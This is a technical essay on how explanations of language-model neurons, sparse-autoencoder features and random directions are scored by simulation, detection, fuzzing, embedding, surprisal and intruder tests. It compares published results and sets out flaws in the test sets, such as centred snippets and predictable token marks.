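where π is the fraction of tokens in the middle position (here 1/17) and κ is the standard deviation of the middle activations divided by their mean. A typical stored set has 20 active snippets and 5 silent ones. If all 20 peaks were equally high, κ would be 0.5 and the rule would score 0.89. Real features score lower because their peaks vary and their neighbouring tokens are often active too.

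Both simulators that Chen tried did worse than the middle-token rule. On about 50 features, the rule scored about 0.72, Jev 0.478 and Llama 3.1 8B 0.386. Chen also trained a small model to predict which tokens in the snippets activate a feature. It scored 0.526 on features it had not seen, and a copy trained without any explanations reached 0.438, most of the full model's score. The copy could use both the text and the token positions, so not all of its score comes from the cropping. The full model did use its explanations, since it kept only 31% of its score when Chen shuffled them.

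Centred snippets should favour learned features over random directions. The middle-token rule predicts nearly all the activations of a unit that is silent except for one sharp peak. A random direction also peaks in the middle of centred snippets, but it has sizeable activations on the other sixteen tokens, which the rule can't predict. If a simulator learned to expect activity in the middle, learned features would gain more than random directions, regardless of their explanations.

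To remove the cue, Chen cut 64-token windows from ordinary web text at random offsets, five around activating tokens and five at random for each of 49 features. On these windows, the middle-token rule's score fell to 0.003. Jev scored 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, while Llama scored 0.194 and 0.019. Of Jev's 0.331, 0.285 came from within passages. Giving every token in a passage the same value would have scored at most 0.166, so Jev's result can't be due to recognising passages alone. This is good evidence that a simulator can get information about tokens from an explanation, at least for learned features.

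Cutting passages out of their context can also distort activations on the first word. GPT-2 behaves abnormally at the first position, which usually holds a start-of-text marker. Without the marker, the first real word takes that position, and its activation vector becomes about 29 times as long as a typical one. When Chen recomputed learned-feature activations without the marker, their median correlation with Neuronpedia's was 0.08, compared with 0.98 when the marker was present. Activations along random directions are proportional to the length of the vector, so their most extreme values would also nearly all fall on first words. The simulation score would then mostly measure whether the simulator expected something unusual there.

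### Evidence that the order survives

A test set can inflate every score and still rank the units correctly. Chen checked whether this was true for the 49 learned features. Chen decided in advance that the cropping would count as harmful if Jev's scores on the stored snippets followed the middle-token rule's scores more closely than they followed Jev's own scores on natural windows.

The rank correlation between Jev's scores on the stored snippets and on natural windows was 0.732, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.87 (the middle-token rule's average score is also 0.732, by coincidence). The rank correlation with the middle-token rule was 0.512. So the cropping affected the scores, but Chen could not show that it had reordered the features. Scores were clearly lower on natural windows, falling for 44 of the 49 features, though part of that drop may come from the longer windows and the larger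 share of random passages. The choice between rival explanations of the same feature was fairly stable, since the best one on the stored snippets was also the best on natural windows for 36 of the 49 features.

This result is only partly reassuring, because Chen's test could miss a moderate reshuffling. On artificial rankings, it didn't start to detect harm until the cropping had a weight of about 0.6 in the scores. All 49 units were also learned features from a single autoencoder. If centred snippets raised the scores of all learned features by the same amount, their order would stay the same but their lead over neurons or random directions would grow. The test could not have detected this change, which would affect any comparison between kinds of unit.

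### Long and short passages in CRATE and GPT-2

Bai and Ma (2024) compared neurons and learned features more directly in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, scoring both on several kinds of test set. They built CRATE, a transformer-like language model whose architecture encourages sparse activations, and compared it with GPT-2-style models that had the same number of layers. Mistral 7B wrote the explanations and Llama 2 7B simulated the activations, so all the scores are low.

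A third test set is modelled on *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), in which Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer transformer. Its excerpts are 8 tokens long, whereas the random-only and top-and-random sets use 64-token passages. The simulator gets 10 top excerpts, 22 spread evenly over the unit's activation range, 5 random ones and 10 top ones cut to 3 tokens. The explainer also gets more varied examples than in the other two tests, so a change in score can come from a better explanation as well as from an easier test.

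CRATE's neurons scored higher than GPT-2's on all three sets of test passages at every model size except one layer, where they scored lower on all three. The size of the gap varied much more with the choice of passages. With 12 layers, CRATE's lead was 0.005 on top-and-random passages, 0.025 on random passages and 0.002 on the short excerpts.

Even the order of neurons and learned features depended on the test. Bai and Ma trained autoencoders on the one-, two- and three-layer models. Averaged over the six layers in those models, their results are roughly as follows.

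| Model and test set | Neurons | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, random only | 0.028 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 design, top and random | 0.047 | 0.060 |
| GPT-2 design, short excerpts | 0.104 | 0.167 |
| CRATE, top and random | 0.079 | 0.062 |
| CRATE, short excerpts | 0.111 | 0.169 |

In CRATE, learned features scored lower than neurons on long passages and much higher on short ones. In the GPT-2 design, they scored about the same as neurons on random passages and much higher on short excerpts. The neurons' slight lead on random passages comes from the one-layer model, where neurons scored 0.089 and learned features 0.029. In the other five layers, learned features scored slightly higher.

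Bai and Ma attribute the poor results on long passages to sparsity. Their learned features were inactive on nearly 99% of tokens, so a 64-token passage contains very few activations for the simulator to find and many tokens where it can wrongly predict one. Among the units they print, a CRATE neuron that responds to text about gene expression scored 0.44 on the top-and-random test and 0.28 on the short excerpts, while a learned feature for dates rose from 0.14 to 0.25. This narrowed the gap between them from 0.30 to 0.03. Part of the feature's gain came from a change in its explanation, which first mentioned months and the word "Bank" and later described calendar dates.

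The models are tiny, the differences are often a hundredth or two, and the averages have no error bars, so the small gaps in the table could easily be noise. The large gain for learned features on short excerpts is harder to dismiss because it appears in both architectures. It also bears on the comparison in Claude 3 Sonnet, where Anthropic used its own pipeline. Learned features may really outscore neurons there, but that type of test suits sparse units best. Bai and Ma did not score random directions, so we don't know whether short excerpts would raise or lower those scores.

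### What the top of one corpus suggests

The explainer's top passages usually come from the same corpus as the test passages. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* shows that a single corpus can be misleading. In that study, annotators saw ten top sentences at a time for units from BERT's final layer, with each set from one of four corpora.

The neuron that fitted three incompatible descriptions was number 221. It had these top sentences:

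- Among questions from the website Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs.
- In passages from Wikipedia, they began with a date and reported a historical event.
- In novels, they described a character taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

Nobody would expect any of these patterns from seeing the others. Neuron 221 was not unusual, since the annotated neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

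The illusion was just as common for random directions as for neurons, and the patterns were about as strong. Where annotators found a pattern, it covered an average of 6.9 of the ten sentences for random directions and 6.8 for neurons, compared with 5.1 for sentences picked at random. The only hint of a difference is that the two annotators disagreed more often about whether there was a pattern for random directions (six cases, or 18%) than for neurons (two cases, or 8%).

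The geometry of BERT's sentence vectors explains much of this. Each collection occupies its own region of the space, and sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore come from one edge of the region and are likely to resemble one another, but that edge differs between collections. The researchers also counted how often a word's frequency rose or fell steadily along a neuron's activation range. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs within a single collection, but for only 1.9% in all four.

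The same sentence can be among the top sentences for many units. In the Quora collection, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top tens. One question about a rap lyric appeared in 56 of those top tens. The illusion persisted when the researchers removed these outliers, so the outliers aren't its only cause.

Testing an explanation on more top passages from the same corpus wouldn't reveal that it fails on other corpora. The explanation "questions about the meaning of songs" would fit more of neuron 221's top Quora questions and would fail only on Wikipedia or the novels. Random directions produce patterns like this, which hold in only one corpus, as readily as neurons do. Tests that use only top passages from one corpus are therefore likely to make neurons and random directions look more alike than they are.

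## Detection and fuzzing: sorting passages and marked tokens

In detection and fuzzing, the scorer answers one yes-or-no question per passage, whereas a simulator has to predict a number for every token. For detection, the scorer decides whether the unit activates anywhere in the passage. For fuzzing, it sees the passage with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens activate the unit. EleutherAI described both methods in a July 2024 post, and Paulo and colleagues presented revised versions at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. Their results cover neurons, learned features and a restricted form of random directions.

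### When a yes-or-no answer is enough

Paulo and colleagues argue that an explanation should work as a classifier, separating passages where a unit is active from those where it is not. A learned feature is inactive on nearly every token, so most of the variation in its activation comes from whether it is active rather than how strongly.

The formula for the middle-token rule also shows when this argument holds. If π is the fraction of all tokens on which the unit is active, and κ is the standard deviation of its nonzero activations divided by their mean, the formula gives the correlation between the true activations and a perfect yes-or-no prediction for every token. For a unit that is active on one token in a thousand, with κ = 0.5, the correlation is 0.89, so the prediction accounts for 80% of the variance. This falls to half if the nonzero activations are more uneven, with κ = 1, and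 to 29% if the unit is active on 90% of tokens, with κ = 0.5.

Yes-or-no scoring is therefore easiest to justify for learned features. An ordinary random direction is almost never inactive, so the scorer would have no inactive passages to reject. Scoring random directions this way requires a rule for when one counts as active. Paulo and colleagues used a random top-k dictionary, an untrained autoencoder made of random directions in which only the k most active count on each token. They did the same for neurons, counting only the 32 or 256 most active.

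### Drawing the passages and asking the questions

To score a unit, Paulo and colleagues divided its range of activations into ten equal groups, or deciles, and drew ten passages from each. They added 100 random passages that don't activate the unit. Weak activations therefore count as much as strong ones, whereas the active half of a top-and-random set contains only the strongest. This makes the test harder, because accuracy was lower in the lower deciles however the researchers chose the explainer's examples. The drop was largest when the explainer was given only top examples, although the resulting explanations were better for ruling out passages that don't activate the unit.

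The scorer, usually Llama 3.1 70B, receives the explanation, a few solved examples and five passages in random order. It returns a one or a zero for each passage. Each passage's chance of being active doesn't depend on the other four, so the scorer can't find the answers by elimination.

In detection, the passages are plain text. In fuzzing, double angle brackets mark some of the tokens, and the scorer is prompted to accept a passage only if every marked token fits the explanation. The marked tokens are activating tokens in the active passages and randomly chosen tokens in the silent ones.

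The score is balanced accuracy, so a scorer that accepts 80 of 100 active passages and rejects 70 of 100 silent ones gets 0.75. In 2024, EleutherAI used 50 active and 20 silent passages for detection.

Fuzzing also worked differently in 2024. The feature was active in all 70 passages, seven from each decile. EleutherAI marked the right tokens in five of every seven passages and tokens where the feature was inactive in the other two. Scorers were very poor at recognising the wrong marks, and EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard. Putting the wrong marks in passages where the feature is inactive makes the task easier, because the subject of the passage may reveal the answer.

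### An explanation that passes fuzzing and fails detection

Suppose a unit activates on the word "the" only in cooking instructions, but the explanation is just "the word 'the'". The table shows five passages and the answers a scorer would give if it applied this explanation literally. The marks appear only in fuzzing.

| Passage | Unit | Detection answer | Fuzzing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stir «the» sauce until it thickens | Active | Yes | Yes |
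| Drain «the» pasta and add butter | Active | Yes | Yes |
| The minister signed the treaty on «Monday» | Silent | Yes | No |
| She caught the train with a «minute» to spare | Silent | Yes | No |
| Rain kept the crowd «away» from the match | Silent | Yes | No |

In detection, the scorer accepts both active passages and all the silent ones, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5. In fuzzing, it gets every answer right and scores 1. Paulo and colleagues expect this pattern when an explanation names the right token but not its context, especially if the token is common.

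The explanation "cooking instructions" would score 1 in detection. Its fuzzing score depends on how strictly the scorer reads the prompt. The word "the" isn't an instruction, so a strict scorer would reject all five passages and score 0.5. A lenient scorer would accept any mark in a recipe and score 1, even though the explanation doesn't identify which token matters. The 2024 version of fuzzing would have penalised the lenient scorer, because some of its recipes would have had the mark on "sauce" or "butter".

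Real explanations can also do well or badly on both tests. One learned feature in Gemma 2 9B activates on "buffer", "buff" and the television character Buffy. When the explainer was given examples from the whole activation range, its explanation covered these uses and scored 0.95 in fuzzing and 0.93 in detection. When it was given only the top-activating examples, its explanation described things that separate or protect and scored 0.80 in fuzzing and 0.74 in detection.

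For another feature, the wider sample produced a worse explanation. The explanation from top examples, about food and leftovers, scored 0.89 in both fuzzing and detection. The one from random examples vaguely described words near prepositions and articles, and scored 0.57 in fuzzing and 0.54 in detection. A low score can therefore result from an unlucky choice of examples as well as from a unit that is hard to explain.

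### Silent passages that are too easy

Detection could show that the explanation "the word 'the'" was too broad because almost every passage contains that word. With a rarer word, such as "buffer", an explanation that is too broad could still score close to 1 on both tests because, as in simulation, the random passages seldom contain the word.

Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Most learned features are active in less than 0.1% of the data, so random silent passages rarely resemble the active ones. They suggest drawing silent passages from text that activates features whose output directions are close to that of the feature being scored. EleutherAI had tried this in 2024, but its version didn't fully account for similar features that activate on the same text.

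EleutherAI also ran the test in reverse by giving a model an explanation and asking it to write ten passages that should activate the feature. For a significant fraction of 300 explanations of GPT-2 features, the passages did not activate the feature. The explanations may have left out necessary context, or the model may have written poor examples.

Testing on equal numbers of active and silent passages also makes explanations look more reliable than they would be on ordinary text. Suppose the scorer accepts 80% of active passages and 20% of silent ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.8. If only 1% of ordinary passages activate the unit, then out of every 1,000 passages the scorer accepts 8 active and 198 silent ones, so only about 4% of the passages it accepts are active. Balanced accuracy still works for comparing units under identical conditions, but a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that the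 explanation picks out the right text 80% of the time.

### What the simpler questions save

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of each method for 100 passages per unit. The last two columns give the cost of scoring 100,000 units with two scorers, at the prices of the time.

| Method | Input tokens per unit | Output tokens per unit | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
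| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, whole passage at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Simulating a whole passage at once costs at least five times as much as fuzzing or detection with the same scorer. With closed models that didn't provide token probabilities, researchers had to simulate one token at a time, which cost roughly 30 times as much as fuzzing or detection.

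Paulo and colleagues think even this comparison is too favorable to simulation. Llama 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave similar fuzzing and detection scores, but Claude's median simulation score was higher (0.33 against 0.29), so simulation benefits more from an expensive model. Simulation with Claude costs $31,500 even by the cheaper procedure, about 47 times the $676 cost of fuzzing with Llama.

Prices have fallen since, but detection is still much cheaper than simulation. For Jev, Chen puts the cost per 100,000 features at $58 for detection and $931 for simulation on a two-level scale, both using 100 passages of 32 tokens.

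Scores can fall if the scorer is too small. When Paulo and colleagues replaced Llama 70B with Llama 8B as the scorer and kept the same explanations, the median score fell from 0.76 to 0.70 in fuzzing and from 0.74 to 0.70 in detection.

### Neurons, learned features and the random dictionary

The main results of Paulo and colleagues are below, given as medians followed by interquartile ranges (the middle half of the scores). Llama 3.1 70B was both explainer and scorer. "Top 32" means that a neuron counts as active on a token only if it is among the 32 most active neurons there.

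| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled explanations | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) | 0.51 (0.45–0.58) |
| Random top-k dictionary | 0.55 (0.50–0.60) | 0.54 (0.50–0.59) |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 256 neurons | 0.59 (0.53–0.65) | 0.57 (0.52–0.62) |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 neurons | 0.62 (0.54–0.70) | 0.59 (0.53–0.64) |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 learned features | 0.73 (0.63–0.83) | 0.70 (0.59–0.79) |
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 learned features | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) |
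| Llama 3.1 8B, top 256 neurons | 0.54 (0.49–0.60) | 0.53 (0.50–0.57) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 neurons | 0.55 (0.51–0.62) | 0.53 (0.50–0.59) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 learned features (MLP output) | 0.79 (0.69–0.86) | 0.79 (0.64–0.85) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 learned features (residual stream) | 0.81 (0.71–0.86) | 0.83 (0.68–0.85) |

Learned features score well above neurons in both models and on both tests. With the larger Gemma dictionary, they score 0.14 higher than the top 32 neurons in fuzzing and 0.15 higher in detection. With Llama's residual-stream dictionary, the gaps are 0.26 and 0.30. Details of the procedure can't account for gaps this large. For the larger Gemma dictionary, the researchers varied the length of the passages, the number and choice of the explainer's examples, and the explainer itself, and every median stayed between 0.70 and 0.77. Human-written explanations for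 100 of the features scored 0.75 and 0.74, about the same as Llama's explanations.

The gap is between typical units, and in Gemma some neurons outscore some learned features. A quarter of Gemma's top-32 neurons score at least 0.70 in fuzzing, while a quarter of its learned features score 0.67 or less. In Llama, the middle halves of the two groups' scores don't overlap.

Llama's neurons score about the same as the random dictionary, at 0.55 and 0.53 against 0.55 and 0.54. But the random directions were probably in Gemma, so we can't conclude from these scores that Llama's neurons are no more interpretable than random directions in Llama. The paper doesn't state outright which model the random dictionary was for, but the same row of scores appears in several of its tables about Gemma 2 9B, and none of its tables has a separate row for random directions in Llama.

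Neurons and random directions can therefore be soundly compared only within Gemma, where the top 32 neurons outscore the random dictionary by 0.07 in fuzzing and 0.05 in detection. Neurons score higher than random directions, but their scores are closer to those of random directions than to those of learned features. Scores don't carry over from one model to another, since the top 32 neurons have a median fuzzing score of 0.62 in Gemma and 0.55 in Llama.

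Llama has no random dictionary for comparison, but its neurons can't beat random directions by much. Their median scores are only 0.05 and 0.03 above chance, so a larger lead would require random directions to score below chance. Under these two methods, Llama's neurons are barely explainable, even if they beat random directions.

The table has no scores for neurons without the top-k restriction. Keeping the top 32 neurons instead of the top 256 raises Gemma's median scores slightly, so part of the score gap between neurons and the other units depends on k and on how sparse each kind of unit is.

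Individual scores near the bottom of the table mean very little. If the scorer guessed at random on each of 200 passages, the middle half of the scores would lie between about 0.48 and 0.52. For shuffled explanations in fuzzing, the middle half is much wider, from 0.45 to 0.57, probably because an irrelevant explanation can happen to fit one set of passages better than the other. A quarter of shuffled explanations score 0.57 or more, which is higher than a typical Llama neuron's score with its own explanation. A researcher would need the median of many units to tell such neurons from chance.

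### A rule that reads only the marks

Neuronpedia stores fuzzing results alongside its explanations. According to its *eleuther_fuzz* page, which defines the score, a run uses ten passages from each of ten activation quantiles and 100 silent passages with random tokens marked. The GPT-2 small runs that Chen examined in October 2026 were smaller, with 20 active and five silent passages. One wrong answer on a silent passage therefore lowers the balanced accuracy by 0.1.

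Chen took 1,001 runs for 500 randomly chosen features. The model scorers, mostly Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.838. Chen then tried a rule that uses neither the explanation nor the text and answers "yes" whenever the ninth of the 17 tokens is marked. Its balanced accuracy was 0.979.

The rule works because the program places marks differently in active and silent snippets. It centres active snippets on the strongest activation, so the ninth token nearly always has a mark. For silent snippets, it picks random positions to mark but resets its random number generator to the same starting value each time. The marks therefore land in the same places in every silent snippet of a run, and almost never on the ninth token.

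The number of marks also reveals whether a snippet is active. In active snippets, the program marks the tokens whose activation is at least 30% of the snippet's maximum. In silent snippets, it marks a fixed number of tokens, equal to the average number with any activation in active snippets, rounded up. Many activations fall below the 30% threshold, so silent snippets have more marks, on average 3.6 compared with 1.9. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the number of marks differs from the fixed number for silent snippets scored 0.969.

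Chen also derives the highest score that such a rule can reach. Let S be anything one can read off the marks, such as their number, and let p₊(s) and p₋(s) be the shares of active and silent items in which S has the value s. No rule that uses only S can have a balanced accuracy above

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_s \left| p_+(s) - p_-(s) \right|\right)$$

The best rule answers "yes" for every value that is more common among active snippets than among silent ones. Suppose all silent snippets have four marks, but only 10% of active ones do. The differences add up to 1.8, and the limit is 0.95. The rule reaches this limit by answering "yes" unless a snippet has four marks, which accepts 90% of the active snippets and rejects all the silent ones. If the shares are the same for active and silent snippets, the limit is 0.5.

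The 0.979 depends on an inference about which version of the program Neuronpedia was running. The stored runs don't record which tokens had marks, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the code of the version he inferred. If that inference is wrong, only the positions of the marks in silent snippets would change. Chen calculated that if those positions were completely random, with about 3.6 marks on 17 tokens, the ninth token would have a mark about a fifth of the time and the rule's score would drop to 0.880. That is still above 0.838, but the rule would score higher on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is not a significant difference. The 0.969 for the rule based on the number of marks would not change, because that rule doesn't use positions.

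Other pipelines have the same problem in different forms. Neuronpedia's newer runs for the small model Gemma 2 2B use 127-token windows in which the peak can fall anywhere, so the middle-token rule scores only 0.552. But silent windows average 19.9 marked tokens and active ones 9.2, and the rule that counts marks scored 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the model scorers. These results come from only 27 runs covering 12 features.

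The current version of delphi, the software Paulo and colleagues released, doesn't centre its passages by default, but it marks the same token position in every silent passage. Only 4.3% of active passages have a mark there, and answering "yes" when that position has no mark scored 0.978. Chen also found that ten of the 50 active test passages for each feature had been among the explainer's examples, which gives the explanation an unfair advantage.

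### Whether the scorers use the marks

To test whether the scorers used the shortcut in the data, Chen looked for stored items from 50 features where the middle-token rule gives the wrong answer, and found only 16 for each of three scorers. The three scorers accepted nine, nine and ten of the 11 active snippets with no mark in the middle, and all three rejected all five silent snippets with a mark there. The scorers therefore seldom followed the rule, but 16 items are too few to rule out some influence.

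It is less clear whether the scorers used the number of marks. They tended to do better on features where the rule based on that number also did better, with rank correlations of about 0.3. The scorers may have used the number, or some features may be easier for both the rule and the scorers. An ordinary correlation, computed from the scores instead of their ranks, showed no clear relationship.

In the results of Paulo and colleagues, the median score with shuffled explanations was 0.51 in fuzzing, the same as in detection, where no tokens are marked. A scorer that relied on the marks alone would do well with any explanation, so this is also some evidence that the scorer doesn't ignore the explanation. It could still use the marks to settle doubtful cases when the explanation is roughly right.

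### Matched marks and dense units

Chen proposes a repair called matched marks. Each silent passage gets marks at the same positions as in a randomly chosen active passage of the same feature and length. If the active passage has marks on its ninth and tenth tokens, the silent passage does too. The number and positions of the marks then follow the same pattern in both sets, so any rule that uses only the marks has an expected balanced accuracy of exactly 0.5.

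Chen derived this method but did not build or score any items with it. The method also covers only the marks themselves. Copied positions may fall on commas or parts of words in the silent passage, and a scorer could still learn to reject marks that look arbitrary. Chen therefore recommends reporting the scorer's score alongside that of the best rule that ignores the explanation.

The shortcut of counting marks might work better for some kinds of unit than for others. If a sparse unit activates on one token per active passage, the program would put one mark in every passage, active or silent, and counting would not help tell them apart. If a dense unit activates on twelve tokens per active passage but only three reach 30% of the maximum, active passages would have three marks and silent ones twelve, so counting would give a perfect score.

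A scorer could also benefit without counting the marked tokens, because the prompt requires every one of them to fit the explanation, and twelve random tokens are more likely than one to include a clear misfit. Both effects could raise the fuzzing scores of densely active neurons and random directions, making their gap to learned features look smaller than it is. This is an inference from how the program places the marks, and nobody has tested it on neurons or random directions. The effect may also be weaker in the results of Paulo and colleagues, because the top-k restriction limits how often a unit counts as active.

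Detection avoids the problem because its passages have no marks. On 50 of the GPT-2 features, Jev's balanced accuracy in detection was 0.803 with the right explanations and 0.504 with shuffled ones, so its answers did depend on the explanation. Detection also ranks the random dictionary, Gemma's neurons and Gemma's learned features in the same order as fuzzing, with a slightly larger gap between neurons and learned features, so the marks can't account for that order.

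## Embedding, surprisal and intruder scores

In detection and fuzzing, a large language model has to judge every passage against the explanation. Paulo and colleagues also proposed two scores that don't require this judgement. Embedding scoring measures how similar the explanation is to each passage, and surprisal scoring measures how much the explanation helps a model predict the passage. Two of the same researchers later proposed intruder detection, which doesn't use an explanation. Researchers have yet to publish scores for neurons, learned features and random directions together under any of these three methods.

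### The explanation as a search query

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, its embedding, in such a way that texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Search engines use these models to find documents that fit a query. In embedding scoring, the explanation is the query and the test passages are the documents. Paulo and colleagues put the explanation into a short instruction to retrieve related sentences and embedded it with a model of 400 million parameters. They then computed the cosine similarity between the query's vector q and each passage's vector d:

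$$\cos(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The embedding score is the AUROC of these similarities, which is the probability that a random active passage is closer to the explanation than a random silent one.

Suppose a unit activates on the names of musical instruments and its explanation is "musical instruments". The similarities below are invented.

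| Passage | Unit | Similarity to the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| She tuned the cello before the concert | Active | 0.62 |
| The choir sang without accompaniment | Silent | 0.52 |
| The museum owns a drum from the 1640s | Active | 0.48 |
| He sold his guitar to pay the dentist | Active | 0.41 |
| The council approved the new car park | Silent | 0.20 |
| Interest rates rose again in March | Silent | 0.17 |

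Pairing each of the three active passages with each of the three silent ones gives nine pairs. The cello passage ranks above all three silent ones, while the drum and guitar passages each rank above two but below the choir passage. The active passage ranks higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the score is 7/9, or 0.78. The explanation is perfect, but the score is below 1 because the choir passage is more musical as a whole than the one about the dentist.

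The method uses about 4,000 tokens for a hundred passages, and Paulo and colleagues put its cost for 100,000 units at $50, less than a tenth of the cost of detection with Llama 70B. Using an embedding model with 7 billion parameters did not significantly improve the scores. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines the method with fuzzing and detection to search 16,384 features for badly explained ones.

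For learned features in the larger Gemma 2 9B dictionary, the median embedding score was about 0.68, and the middle half scored between 0.57 and 0.80. Shuffled explanations had a median of 0.51, and their middle half scored between 0.44 and 0.57. The lowest quarter of learned features therefore scored no higher than the top quarter of shuffled explanations.

The 0.68 is an AUROC, while the same dictionary's 0.74 in detection is a balanced accuracy, so the two aren't directly comparable. If the similarities of active and silent passages followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.68 would correspond to a balanced accuracy of 0.63 at the best cutoff. The embedding model separates the passages less well than you would think from comparing 0.68 with 0.74.

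The embedding score also seems to depend more on how the explanation is written. Explanations based only on top examples did worst in fuzzing and detection but best on the embedding score, with a median of 0.70, compared with 0.66 for explanations based on random examples. Human-written explanations reached 0.71 and Llama's 0.67, though the two scored about the same in fuzzing and detection. These differences are small, but a concise explanation that names one topic is plausibly a better search query than a broad one that also covers weak activations.

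None of this shows where neurons or random directions would rank. In the tables of Paulo and colleagues, the random top-k dictionary has fuzzing and detection scores but no embedding score, and the table that includes neurons has no embedding column. Cost can't be the reason, because the explanations already existed and, at the paper's prices, embedding scores for 500 neurons and 500 random directions would have cost about 50 cents.

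### Predicting the passage with and without the explanation

Surprisal scoring assumes that a good explanation makes the passages that activate a unit easier to predict. The scorer is a base model, which is trained only to continue text. Its prompt lists several descriptions, each followed by sentences that fit it, and ends with the explanation being scored and one test passage. The researcher then records the probability the model assigned to that passage.

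Some passages are easy to predict whatever precedes them, so Paulo and colleagues subtract a baseline. They repeat the calculation with a stock explanation, "Various unrelated sentences". If x is the passage, z the explanation, z₀ the stock explanation and p the scorer's probability, the information value of the explanation for that passage is

$$I(x; z) = \log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid z_0)$$

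Suppose the explanation "musical instruments" raises the log-probability of the cello passage from −61 to −58. The information value is 3, so the passage has become about 20 times as probable. If the same explanation lowers the log-probability of the passage about interest rates from −40 to −41, that passage's information value is −1. The interest-rate passage is still far more probable than the cello passage, but the comparison with the stock explanation correctly ranks the cello passage higher. The surprisal score is the AUROC of the information values.

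Paulo and colleagues used the base version of Llama 3.1 70B for surprisal scoring. Like the form of simulation that takes less compute, this method needs the probabilities of tokens in the prompt. The paper's tables of medians omit surprisal, even for learned features. The researchers think the set-up needs improvement, partly because surprisal agreed least with their other scores.

### Scores that ignore the active token

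Neither method tells the scorer where in a passage the unit activates. Suppose a second unit is active in the same three passages about instruments, but on the word before the instrument ("the", "a" and "his"). With the explanation "musical instruments", this unit also gets an embedding score of 0.78, because nothing in the calculation has changed. Its surprisal score would also match the first unit's. A fuzzing scorer would see marks on "the", "a" and "his" and should reject them.

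Detection shares this limitation, but its scorer can search the passage for a word that fits the explanation. An embedding model compresses the whole passage into one vector, and a single word may have little effect on it. Surprisal is somewhat more sensitive to single words, because the probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and an explanation that names a rare word can make that word much more probable. The gain is smaller for a common word. If the explanation "the word 'the'" raises the probability of one "the" from 0.2 to 0.3, the information value grows by only 0.4, and ordinary variation in the other 31 tokens can easily exceed that.

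Both scores should therefore be higher for units that respond to the subject of a passage, including those that stay active throughout it, than for units that respond to punctuation, grammar or a common word in a particular position. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature for conjunctions such as "plus" that scored well in simulation but below chance in embedding scoring. A unit that activates on only one token per passage can still score well if that token reveals the subject, as "cello" does.

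If the activations of random directions depend largely on the subject of the text, the gap between random directions and learned features should be smaller under embedding scoring than under fuzzing. Nobody has tested this prediction. Learned features that track subjects would also score better under embedding scoring, so how much the gap narrows depends on how common such features are in the dictionary.

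### Finding the odd one out

All the scores so far depend on both how coherent a unit is and how well the explainer described it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, remove the explainer's influence. They consider a feature interpretable if a person who has seen some of the passages that activate it can recognise others, even if nobody can describe the pattern.

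Intruder scoring adapts an older test in which people look for the word that doesn't belong in a group. The judge sees five 32-token passages and tries to pick out the intruder. Four of them activate the feature, all from the same decile of its activation range, while the intruder activates other features but not this one. Double angle brackets mark the active tokens in the four genuine passages and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder. The feature's score is the judge's accuracy averaged over the deciles, and random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

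The features came from four sparse autoencoders trained on the MLP outputs of SmolLM2 135M, a small open model. Paulo and Belrose acted as the human judges for 56 features and found the intruder 65% of the time, or 78% in the highest deciles. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the same features and ranked them much as the humans did, with a rank correlation of 0.85. It was usually less accurate than the humans, which suggests it wasn't relying on patterns too complicated for people to notice. On a smaller set of 40 features, the two humans' scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, and Claude's correlated at 0.86 and 0.69 with theirs. The human judges had designed the test and saw only 10 to 20 trials for most features, so outside judges might do worse. The judge model also has to be strong enough, since Llama 3.1 8B was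 right only 27% of the time.

Detection and fuzzing assume that a feature is essentially either on or off. In a variant of the intruder test that bears on this assumption, all five passages activate the feature, but one comes from a different decile of activation strength. If most features had a single meaning and only two states, the judge could only guess. Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weakest activation among four of the strongest 51% of the time. With one strong activation among weak ones, it was right only about 13% of the time, perhaps because the strong passage showed the pattern most clearly and so looked least like an intruder. The strength of an activation therefore carries some meaning that a yes-or-no score ignores.

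Paulo and Belrose also tried to replace the judge with an embedding model of only 22 million parameters. They took a query passage q, a set of n active passages with embeddings a₁ to aₙ and a set of n silent ones with embeddings b₁ to bₙ, and computed how much closer the query is to the active set:

$$s(q) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ \cos(q, a_i) - \cos(q, b_i) \right]$$

An active query should have a higher value than a silent one, and the AUROC measures how reliably it does. Most results were close to 0.5, even in comparisons between distant deciles, and only the highest decile reached 0.64 to 0.70. Paulo and Belrose attribute the low scores to the method's low sensitivity to the active token, since an ordinary embedding model is unlikely to interpret the angle brackets correctly. This supports the first half of the prediction above, that embeddings miss token-level patterns, but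 only for learned features.

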